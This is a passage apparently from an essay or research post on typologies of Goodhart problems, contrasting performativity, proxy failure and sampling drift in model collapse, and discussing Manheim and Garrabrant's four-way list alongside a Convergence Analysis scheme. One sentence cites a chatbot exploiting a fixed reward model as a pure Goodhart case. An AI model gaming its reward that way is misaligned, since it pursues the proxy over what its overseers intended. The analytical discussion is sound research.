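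A fifth kind would therefore mix a mechanism with an outcome. Performativity describes how a model affects its data, and Goodhart's law describes a proxy that fails under optimization. A contaminated corpus can involve both. The video platform involves only performativity, and a chatbot exploiting a fixed reward model involves only Goodhart's law. Pure sampling loss involves neither, because it would happen in any population that copied itself from small samples.

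Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* presents an alternative to the four-way list, a scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis that sorts the causes of Goodhart problems by those three features. A new scheme might describe repeated loops better, since Manheim and Garrabrant mostly model a single act of selection or intervention. They mention selection across generations only in a footnote that compares it to evolution. The comparison fits curated loops well, but the footnote leaves out drift, the part of evolution that most resembles model collapse without selection.
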